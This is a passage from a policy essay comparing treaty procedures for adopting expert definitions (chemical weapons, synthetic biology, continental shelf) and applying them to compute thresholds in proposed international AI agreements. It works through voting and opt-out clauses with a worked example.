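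Based on these figures, it seems the parties could easily have compromised by adopting the broad definition with exemptions, which would have added only a few dozen sites. However, nine of the 32 governments could not give an exact number, and most of the world's governments had not replied. One likely reason the parties didn't compromise is that waiting did little harm to any of them. In 2018 the Board knew of no case in which anyone had made nerve or blister agents, or their precursors, biologically. Toxins such as ricin are better suited to biological methods, but extracting ricin from its natural source was still much simpler at the time.

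Leaving the question open means that two companies can sell the same chemical while only one faces declarations and possible inspections. The OPCW also cannot choose a site for routine inspection if it doesn't know the site exists. But the treaty still bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed and however it was made, so an undeclared fermentation plant cannot legally make one. A party can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, although no party did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

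OPCW's *Response by the Director-General to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2018) reported that declaration practices still varied and suggested that the parties' review conference in November 2018 consider biological processes as part of a wider review of industrial verification. Neither that conference nor the next one, in May 2023, agreed on a final document. One of the Conference's annual sessions may have settled the phrase's meaning since, but given the split in practice and the two failed reviews, the question is probably still open in 2026.

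### Adding Novichok agents to the list

The same parties acted much faster on another gap in the treaty's coverage. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. No Novichok was on the treaty's schedules. That April the Board recommended that the parties consider reviewing the schedules, which they had never changed. The Director-General replied that only a party could propose a change, and that the Board's role was to advise on any proposal.

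OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that Canada, the Netherlands and the United States made a joint proposal on 16 October 2018 under the treaty's simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes. The Director-General evaluates a proposal, and the Executive Council, a body of 41 states, makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the full Conference decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. An approved change binds every party 180 days after notice, with no right to opt out.

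Russia objected to the joint proposal and made its own, which had five elements. According to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*, negotiations led Russia to replace its first two elements with the text of the joint proposal and to drop the fifth. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) is the decision adopting the second. The additions include two large families of Novichok agents, one further Novichok and some carbamates that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War.

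Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal. Listing the agents gave the OPCW the right to monitor the small quantities that states may keep for purposes such as testing gas masks (Chemistry World, 2019). The gap in the law was therefore much like the one for fermentation plants, because in both cases the ban applied but the monitoring did not.

The parties took 13 months to decide on the Novichok proposal and had spent more than 20 years on "produced by synthesis". The attack made the listing urgent, and governments had few companies to protect because no legitimate industry sells Novichoks. A chemist can also check from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to a listed family. Procedure mattered too, because a party's formal proposal started a series of deadlines, and Russia had to negotiate or risk losing a vote. By contrast, governments could carry on as before without responding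 to the Board's advice about synthesis.

A party could probably propose a change to Part IX through the same procedure. Other parties might object that adding thousands of sites is not a technical matter, in which case the change would need a full amendment. The Conference could also agree on an interpretation, as it did for scheduled chemicals in 1997.

### Synthetic biology as a "starting point"

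Almost every state is a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on conserving and using living things, but the United States is not. In 2014 the treaty's conference of the parties set up an expert group on synthetic biology, which roughly means engineering organisms with new or redesigned genetic parts. The group's tasks included writing an operational definition to allow further work, according to *Synthetic Biology and the CBD* (2016), a brief from ICSWGSB, a coalition of campaign groups.

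The experts called synthetic biology a "further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology". Under their definition, people in the field use science and engineering together so that they can more quickly and easily understand organisms, their genetic material and other biological systems, or design, make and alter them. Their wording is close to a definition that scientific committees advising the European Commission had published in 2014, so experts were already converging on similar language.

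A regulator would find the wording difficult to apply. A laboratory might insert one gene into maize by a method that has been routine for 20 years. This uses science and engineering to modify an organism, but the definition sets no threshold for how new a method must be to count as a "further development". Software that helps researchers understand a genome might also qualify, although it alters nothing.

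In decision XIII/17 of December 2016, the parties acknowledged the definition as the outcome of the expert group's work and considered it "useful as a starting point" for scientific and technical deliberations, according to the text in *Synthetic biology* on InforMEA, the UN's portal for environmental treaties. *Four steps forward, one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* (2016), by the campaign group ETC Group, reported that countries had agreed on a working definition. That is fair if it means that delegates could now discuss the same subject, but wrong as a claim about law, because the decision does not commit anyone to regulate what the definition covers.

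The parties could be this cautious because binding rules on modified organisms did not depend on the definition. The Cartagena Protocol, a separate treaty under the Convention, uses its own term, "living modified organism", which means a living thing with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. Most organisms made by synthetic biologists fit that description, so parties to the Protocol already have duties when, for example, an exporter ships engineered seeds for planting. The rules leave more of a gap for products that are not alive. Engineered yeast that makes a perfume ingredient is a living modified organism, but the purified ingredient is not.

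Later decisions have dealt more with the technology's future development than with its definition. In 2018 the parties agreed that they needed regular "horizon scanning" for new developments, according to InforMEA. They also recognised that they had still not completed an analysis, first requested in 2014, of whether synthetic biology met their criteria for new and emerging issues. According to the Third World Network, a campaign organisation, in 2024 they set up another expert group and began work on an action plan to help developing countries build expertise.

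By July 2026 negotiators had a draft decision to create another group, which would assess five areas, including artificial cells, microbiome engineering, and AI and computational biology. IIFB (2026), a forum of indigenous peoples, wanted to add a sixth area on the social, economic and cultural effects on indigenous peoples and local communities. Third World Network reported that drafts going to the parties' seventeenth conference still contained bracketed text, meaning wording that negotiators had not agreed. Ten years after the parties accepted a starting point, they were still deciding what experts should study next. The process has not produced a legal category, though it may be reasonable for a field that keeps changing.

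### Who must accept the edge of the continental shelf?

Experts have more legal influence over the seabed. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, every coastal state has rights to the resources of its continental shelf out to at least 200 nautical miles from the coast. It can claim more where the submerged edge of the continent extends further. Article 76 sets out how to measure that edge.

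The calculation starts from the foot of the continental slope, where the seabed levels out towards the deep ocean floor. A state may draw its limit up to 60 nautical miles beyond the foot, or as far out as the thickness of the sedimentary rock is at least 1 per cent of the distance back to the foot. At 80 nautical miles from the foot, the sediment must be at least 0.8 nautical miles thick, or about 1.5 kilometres. Other rules set a maximum distance. If geologists place the foot ten nautical miles further out, the limit under the first method moves by up to ten nautical miles, so a judgement about the shape of the seabed can gain or lose a state a great deal of oil, gas or minerals.

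A state that wants a continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles must send its data to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, whose 21 members are specialists in geology, geophysics or hydrography, serving in their personal capacity. The Commission makes recommendations, but it cannot set the limits for the state. Under Article 76(8) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, limits that the state sets "on the basis of" the recommendations are "final and binding". If the state disagrees with the recommendations, it can send a revised or new submission.

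Woker (2024) counted 40 recommendations by the Commission in more than 20 years and found that states had used only 12 of them to establish final and binding limits. States did not necessarily reject all of the other 28, since a government may be slow to act, but Woker found various disagreements between states and the Commission. Some submissions never reach a recommendation. By August 2021 the Commission had deferred 20 of the 96 it had received, because another state was in a dispute over the area and would not let the Commission consider them.

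Lawyers disagree about whom the final limits bind. On the narrow view, they bind only the coastal state, which can no longer push them outwards, while other states keep the right to protest. Only the coastal state and the Commission take a full part in the process, so it would be odd if the procedure could take away other states' right to object. On the broader view, the limits bind all parties to the convention, because each party accepted Article 76(8) when it joined. If the limits did not bind them all, a coastal state could go through years of surveys and review and still have no secure title to its seabed.

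The broader view better fits the purpose of a procedure meant to produce stable limits. Even on that view, other parties can argue that a state did not follow the recommendations. In 2014 Japan declared limits around Oki-no-Tori Shima, two small uninhabitable rocks in the Pacific, and the northern part of the area is broader than the Commission had specified in 2012. If that part is not "on the basis of" the recommendations, it is not final for anyone. The convention also leaves neighbouring states to settle the boundaries between them. Noyes, in *Judicial and Arbitral Proceedings and the Outer Limits of the Continental Shelf*, expects courts to play only a limited role, so some of these arguments may never reach a judge.

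The Commission's criteria have influenced at least one state outside the treaty. The United States has not joined the convention, but in 2023 it announced limits for its extended continental shelf, which it had calculated using the Article 76 formulas. It had no recommendation from the Commission, so it could not claim that Article 76(8) made those limits final.

### How the cases compare with an AI panel

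| Case | Who asked the experts | What adoption required | Cost of non-adoption | Did practice converge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Produced by synthesis" | The parties' Conference | An agreed interpretation or a change to the annex | Uneven declarations and some sites beyond routine inspection | No |
| Synthetic biology | The conference of the parties | A decision to use the definition in rules, or a treaty change | Small for living organisms, larger for other products | In experts' wording, but not in a common legal rule |
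| Continental shelf | The coastal state, through its submission | The state sets limits on the basis of the recommendations | Limits that are not final | Partly |

The UN's AI Panel is most like the chemical weapons Board, because governments can hear either body's findings without having to adopt them. If the Panel defined frontier AI, governments could leave the definition unanswered for as long as they have left the Board's. The Panel's position is weaker in one respect, because the Board was answering a question from the parties about words in their own treaty, and the Panel has no such question or treaty.

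A disputed definition could also do more damage in AI than in chemical weapons control or biotechnology. The chemical weapons ban covers even weapons that its schedules do not list, and the Cartagena Protocol covers most engineered organisms, whatever the field is called. If an AI treaty imposed duties only for "frontier" systems, a government that rejected the definition might conclude that it had no duties regarding a dangerous model.

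Delay would also matter more for a definition of frontier AI than for the foot of a continental slope, which does not move during negotiations. The Novichok listing, a fast case, took almost 20 months from the first proposal to its entry into force in June 2020. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, it falls about sixfold in that time.

The continental shelf procedure depends on an incentive that states lack in the case of frontier AI. A coastal state submits its data because it wants secure rights to more seabed, and it has reason to accept a recommendation that grants most of its claim. A state whose company has trained a powerful model mostly takes on obligations when experts classify the model as frontier AI, so it has less reason to volunteer evidence or accept an unwelcome answer.

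## How an AI agreement could give a panel's threshold legal force

The drafters of an AI treaty could try to avoid decades of argument over a definition by putting a numerical threshold in the text and deciding in advance who may change it. Researchers have published several draft agreements that do this. None has official standing, but they show how much power the researchers would give to experts.

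### What the published drafts propose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal for a coalition led by China and the United States. Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By the researchers' count, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale without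 special permission.

A Coalition Technical Body would maintain these figures. Its Director-General could change them immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council's only initial members would be China and the United States, each with a veto. For routine changes, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the technical body may update most definitions unless a Council member vetoes the update. So if one of the two governments did nothing, a routine change would stand but an emergency change would lapse. The draft's wording is less clear, because under one article the technical body would "propose" changes and under another it would make them.

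The articles on thresholds and revision give the other parties no vote and no right to opt out. They could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. They could also withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised their supreme interests. During those 12 months, they would have to hand over or disable all their large clusters of AI chips.

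Under the draft, anyone who develops AI above the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. Other parties could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military force, which the Council would review afterwards. A country outside the Council would have no vote on changes to the limits, yet a change could turn its legal research project into possible grounds for an attack.

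MIRI's *Article III*, another version of the draft, gives an International Superintelligence Agency a more conventional structure, with a conference of all the parties and a council of 15 states. The council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The Director-General has the same 30-day power. Council members seek consensus for 24 hours, then decide by a majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change a threshold, and neither China nor the United States could veto the result. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents this version as preliminary.

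*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a shorter draft treaty, with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation above 10²¹. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review these thresholds. They would also promise to negotiate the creation of an agency that would adjust both thresholds and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build superhuman AI safely. The articles on thresholds contain no voting rule and no procedure for objecting to the agency's decisions, so a state that ratified the treaty would be accepting future thresholds from an agency that did not yet exist.

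The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) have lowest thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses. This uncertainty is a good reason to make a threshold easy to correct, but it also makes it harder for governments to know what they would be signing.

### One proposal under five clauses

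Suppose 30 states are parties to a treaty that requires safety tests for every model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The treaty's scientific panel concludes that smaller models have become dangerous and proposes a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In each of four states, a company is about to release a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the current threshold but above the proposed one.

State A votes for the change. State B votes against it and sends a formal objection before the deadline. State C abstains and sends nothing. State D never joined the treaty. At the conference, 22 parties vote in favour, five vote against and three abstain.

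The table shows whether the new threshold binds each state, and so whether the state must have its company's model tested.

| Clause in the treaty | A votes for | B objects in time | C stays silent | D is not a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel gives advice only | No | No | No | No |
| Parties adopt the figure by consensus | No | No | No | No |
| Two-thirds adjustment binds all parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
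| Tacit acceptance with an opt-out | Yes, after the deadline | No | Yes, after the deadline | No |
| Rolling reference to the panel's current figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

D has not consented to the treaty, so none of the clauses bind it. If D's company wants to sell in A's market, A's own law may still require a test.

If the panel only gives advice, A's vote shows that A agrees with the advice but does not oblige A to follow it. A could require the tests under its own law, or bind itself by a public declaration clearly meant to have legal effect. B did not need to object, and C's silence does not commit it to anything. All three must still test models at 10²⁶ FLOP and above.

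Under the consensus clause, B's objection at the meeting defeats the proposal for everyone, so neither A nor C takes on the new duty, even though A wanted it. If B had kept quiet at the meeting and written a letter of protest a week later, the parties would have had a consensus, and the new threshold would bind A, B and C.

The two-thirds clause produces the opposite result. Abstentions do not count, so the proposal needs 18 of the 27 votes cast, and it passes with 22. It binds A, which supported it, and C, which took no part. It also binds B, whose formal objection has no legal effect because the treaty has no opt-out. B can withdraw from the treaty, but it must still have the model tested if the release falls within the notice period. The drafters should specify whether they mean two-thirds of the votes or two-thirds of the parties. With 19 votes in favour and five against, the proposal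 would pass if the clause meant two-thirds of the votes, but fail if it meant two-thirds of the parties, which requires 20.

Under tacit acceptance, B opts out in time and keeps the old threshold, so its company can release the model untested. A and C become bound when the deadline passes because neither opted out. A government that voted for a change might still opt out if its parliament refused to pass the necessary law. If the opt-out period is six months, none of the companies has to test a model released before it ends, unless the parties agree to apply the threshold provisionally.

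Under a rolling reference, the new threshold binds A, B and C as soon as the panel makes it final, whatever the result of the conference vote. A's support is unnecessary, B is bound despite its objection, and C is bound even if no official there has read the panel's announcement. A proposal or draft would not bind them. The treaty should state which document contains the current figure and when it takes effect, especially if the panel publishes unedited versions first.

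### What the parties gain and lose with speed

The rolling reference is the fastest of these clauses, and speed matters more for AI than for most subjects of treaties. Suppose a dangerous ability requires 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the day the panel proposes that figure as the new threshold, and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. If the threshold applies at once, it covers every model with that ability. If the parties need six months' notice before they vote and another six months before the change takes effect, much as in the ozone treaty, a developer will by then need only about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the new threshold will already be too high. If the second period is a full year, to give governments time to opt out, the requirement will have fallen to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

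The panel could allow for the delay by proposing a lower threshold. But that threshold would cover models that were not yet dangerous, and it would be based on a forecast that might be badly wrong.

A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models every year as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus among Council members makes their agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. Consensus does stop either government from raising a threshold alone, but it also lets either one keep an outdated threshold in place, which has much the same effect as raising it. Their draft would reduce this problem by restricting research into more efficient training, if inspectors could enforce the restriction.

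A rolling reference lets the threshold change quickly, but it makes future obligations uncertain, and in AI they could vary widely. A parliament that approves one when the panel's figure is 10²⁶ FLOP does not know whether the figure will be 2 × 10²⁵ or 10²³ in three years. The higher figure would affect a few large companies, while the lower one would also affect many small companies and some universities.

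An opt-out protects a government from such surprises, but it puts the parties that accept the change at a disadvantage. If A accepts the change and B opts out, A's company has to pay for tests and perhaps delay its release by months, while B's company can go straight to market. If A's company loses customers as a result, A might opt out of the next change even if it agrees with the panel's science.

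### How much one opt-out could remove

The effect of an opt-out depends heavily on which state uses it. By the United Nations Panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. If only China opted out of a lower threshold, states with 85 per cent of that computing power would apply it. If only the United States opted out, the share would be 25 per cent, and if both did, it would be 10 per cent.

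These shares are only a rough guide to how many models would escape the threshold, because companies also use the clusters to run existing models and can rent computing power abroad. A treaty could cover training in a party's territory, training by a party's companies, or both. If it covered only training in a party's territory, an American company could train its model in B to avoid a threshold that the United States had accepted.

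A small state's opt-out could therefore matter more than its current share suggests. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format. Ten thousand of them, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost roughly $300 million. That is a lot for most research institutes but not for a wealthy government that wants to attract AI companies.

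The concentration of computing power also makes a fair voting rule hard to design. Suppose China and the United States are among the 30 parties and each state has one vote. The other 28 hold at most 10 per cent of the computing power, yet they could easily reach a two-thirds majority for an adjustment that China and the United States opposed and that mainly affected those two. Neither country is likely to join on such terms.

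Negotiators could adapt the ozone treaty's original solution and require the states in the majority to hold at least half of the computing power. On the Panel's figures, nothing could then pass without the United States, while the United States and 19 smaller parties could outvote China. That would give China an obvious reason to refuse. The parties could instead require a separate majority among the leading developers of AI. But if that group had only two members, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues propose something close to this. They want only a few governments to have a say in changes, so that decisions are quick, and they want those to be the governments the agreement could not work without.

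### Safeguards a treaty could include

Drafters could make a fast procedure easier to accept by limiting how far it can move the threshold. For example, the panel might be allowed to change the threshold by no more than a factor of three in any year, and never to below 10²⁵ FLOP without a full amendment. The change from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁵ is fivefold, so it would take two steps. The first could lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁵, which would already cover the four models in the example. With these limits, a parliament would know the strictest threshold it could face in each of the next few years. But a breakthrough might reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability by more than the limit allowed.

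The 30-day power in the MIRI drafts would help in that case. A large training run takes months, so a developer could usually survive a 30-day pause, and the panel would have time to show governments its evidence. The drafts do not specify whether the Director-General could renew an emergency change. A treaty should forbid renewal without new evidence, because otherwise a temporary measure could last for years without anyone else's approval.

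Regular review would help keep the figure up to date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold in the three years between the MIRI draft's review conferences. The technical body could act sooner, and the draft would let it test models trained legally below the thresholds to see whether the thresholds were still low enough.

A treaty or a figure could also expire. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year term for an agreement that caps training compute. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which the parties would have to accept. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. One weakness of fixed terms, according to Finke, is that developers who expect no renewal can prepare to expand as soon as the limit ends.

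If the expiry date applied only to the panel's latest figure, the whole treaty would not be at risk every few years. The drafters would then have to decide which threshold applied after that figure expired. If the threshold went from 2 × 10²⁵ back to 10²⁶, opponents of the lower figure would only need to delay the next vote to get rid of it. If the lower figure instead stayed in force until the parties agreed on another number, its supporters could keep it by delaying that agreement.

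The agreement could require states that opt out to give reasons. B might have 60 days to publish evidence that its company's model was safe or that the panel's threshold was wrong. It might also have to report every model between the two figures, much as a party to the drug treaty must apply some minimum controls even when it claims an exemption. These duties would discourage careless objections and give the panel information for its next review. But a state could meet a duty to give reasons even if its reasons were bad. Finke points out that North Korea explained its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other states still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid. If the parties want someone to judge B's reasons, they have to give a court or another body that power.

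The treaty should also have separate rules for measuring compute and for choosing the threshold. Measurement is mostly a technical matter, and the published drafts show why somebody needs to keep the rules for it up to date. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, that definition would leave out most of the work in many training runs. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number in the developer's format, whichever is higher. Because the drafts count operations differently, the same model could be legal under one and illegal under the other, even though both ban training above "10²⁴ FLOP".

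A panel could reasonably correct an error like this without asking every government. The parties should choose the risk level themselves, but they could let the panel estimate the corresponding number of FLOP. Its estimate would be rough. Scholefield and colleagues quote a warning from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

Changing how training compute is counted can have the same effect as changing the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model's initial training and 2 × 10²⁵ for later refinement. If only the initial training counts, the model is below the threshold. If the panel decides that both count, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. A sensible clause would let the panel settle counting rules alone unless it estimated that a new rule would newly cover or exempt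 more than a few models, in which case the parties would have to vote.

Experts may also have to advise on raising a threshold once better safeguards exist. Finke suggests asking them narrow questions, such as whether a system has withstood a defined attack, rather than whether AI is safe overall. Even this approach can go wrong, as it could have in one trial Finke describes. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that raised its threshold automatically after the first result would have raised it too soon.

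### Who wants experts to have this power?

Supporters of a strong technical body argue that governments cannot negotiate as quickly as AI improves, and that a mistake might be impossible to reverse. A procedure that takes 18 months is hard to defend if one accepts that an AI system might soon cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues want thresholds set cautiously because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Scholefield and colleagues propose an international network of AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable.

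Others doubt that states would accept such a body or obey it. Finke argues that governments might not want to defer to an expert council. They may weigh the risks differently from one another, with one most worried about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and they may all be more or less cautious than the experts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a more practical argument about AI chips with built-in protections that could enforce rules on their use. Nothing could stop a country with its own chip industry from making chips without the protections, so states would have to keep renegotiating the limits and reach some form of consensus.

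The case for delegation is stronger for a short pause than for a lasting change. A 30-day pause does a developer relatively little harm, and governments can end it if the experts turn out to be wrong. A permanent threshold involves a judgement about acceptable risk, which experts have no special authority to make. The objection about chips is sound, but it applies to every clause in the table, since a state that can ignore an expert's figure can also ignore one it voted for, though having voted for it may make the state less inclined to do so.

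The Call for Control, which leaders signed, is more modest than the researchers' drafts. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the new institution would convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, but the leaders did not propose letting it choose those thresholds or stop anyone from training a model. A state consents to much less when it agrees to attend a meeting than when it agrees to halt a project. Even B might accept a panel's figure if the only consequence were a meeting. The meeting could still be useful, because a government would have to answer questions about a particular model in front of the others.

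People often compare such an institution with the IAEA, the international nuclear agency. The Call does not mention the agency, but Miotti notes that António Guterres supported a similar body for AI in 2023. The comparison works best for verification. IAEA inspectors check nuclear material against each state's declarations, under agreements the state has accepted. They plan inspections around a "significant quantity" of material, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. Inspectors of AI training could similarly compare a developer's declared compute with records from its chips.

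The IAEA is a weaker precedent for changing a legal limit. Its figure of eight kilograms of plutonium guides inspections, but the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency cannot extend that ban to other states or other weapons. That amount of plutonium is also about as dangerous as it was 20 years ago, whereas 10²⁵ FLOP of training produces a far more capable model than it did in 2023. If the IAEA finds a serious violation, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States each have a veto. An AI agency with the same powers would struggle to enforce its rules against those two countries, which matter most for frontier AI.

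In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Consistent with that position, the United States voted against the UN Panel's members five months later. Its argument deserves a serious answer, because a country with three-quarters of the computing power would bear most of the burden of a mistaken threshold but have only one vote among many in a UN body. But the United States has also agreed to an AI dialogue with China, which suggests that it objects less to discussing limits than to letting an outside institution set them.

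China has been more favourable to international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could end up limited to a few countries and companies. The proposal was mainly about coordination and wider access to AI, and it does not commit China to accepting a cap on its own training runs. Beijing might see a cap set while the United States was ahead as a way to preserve the American lead.

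MIRI's summary suggests a gradual route that might suit both governments better than an immediate treaty. They would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and would start tracking the AI chips within their borders. Later they would notify each other before major training runs, then jointly test verification methods before agreeing on binding limits. At the notification stage, a panel's proposal to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would mean sending more notices. Even that could be sensitive, because a notice reveals what a rival is about to build, but it would be much easier to accept than an order to stop training.
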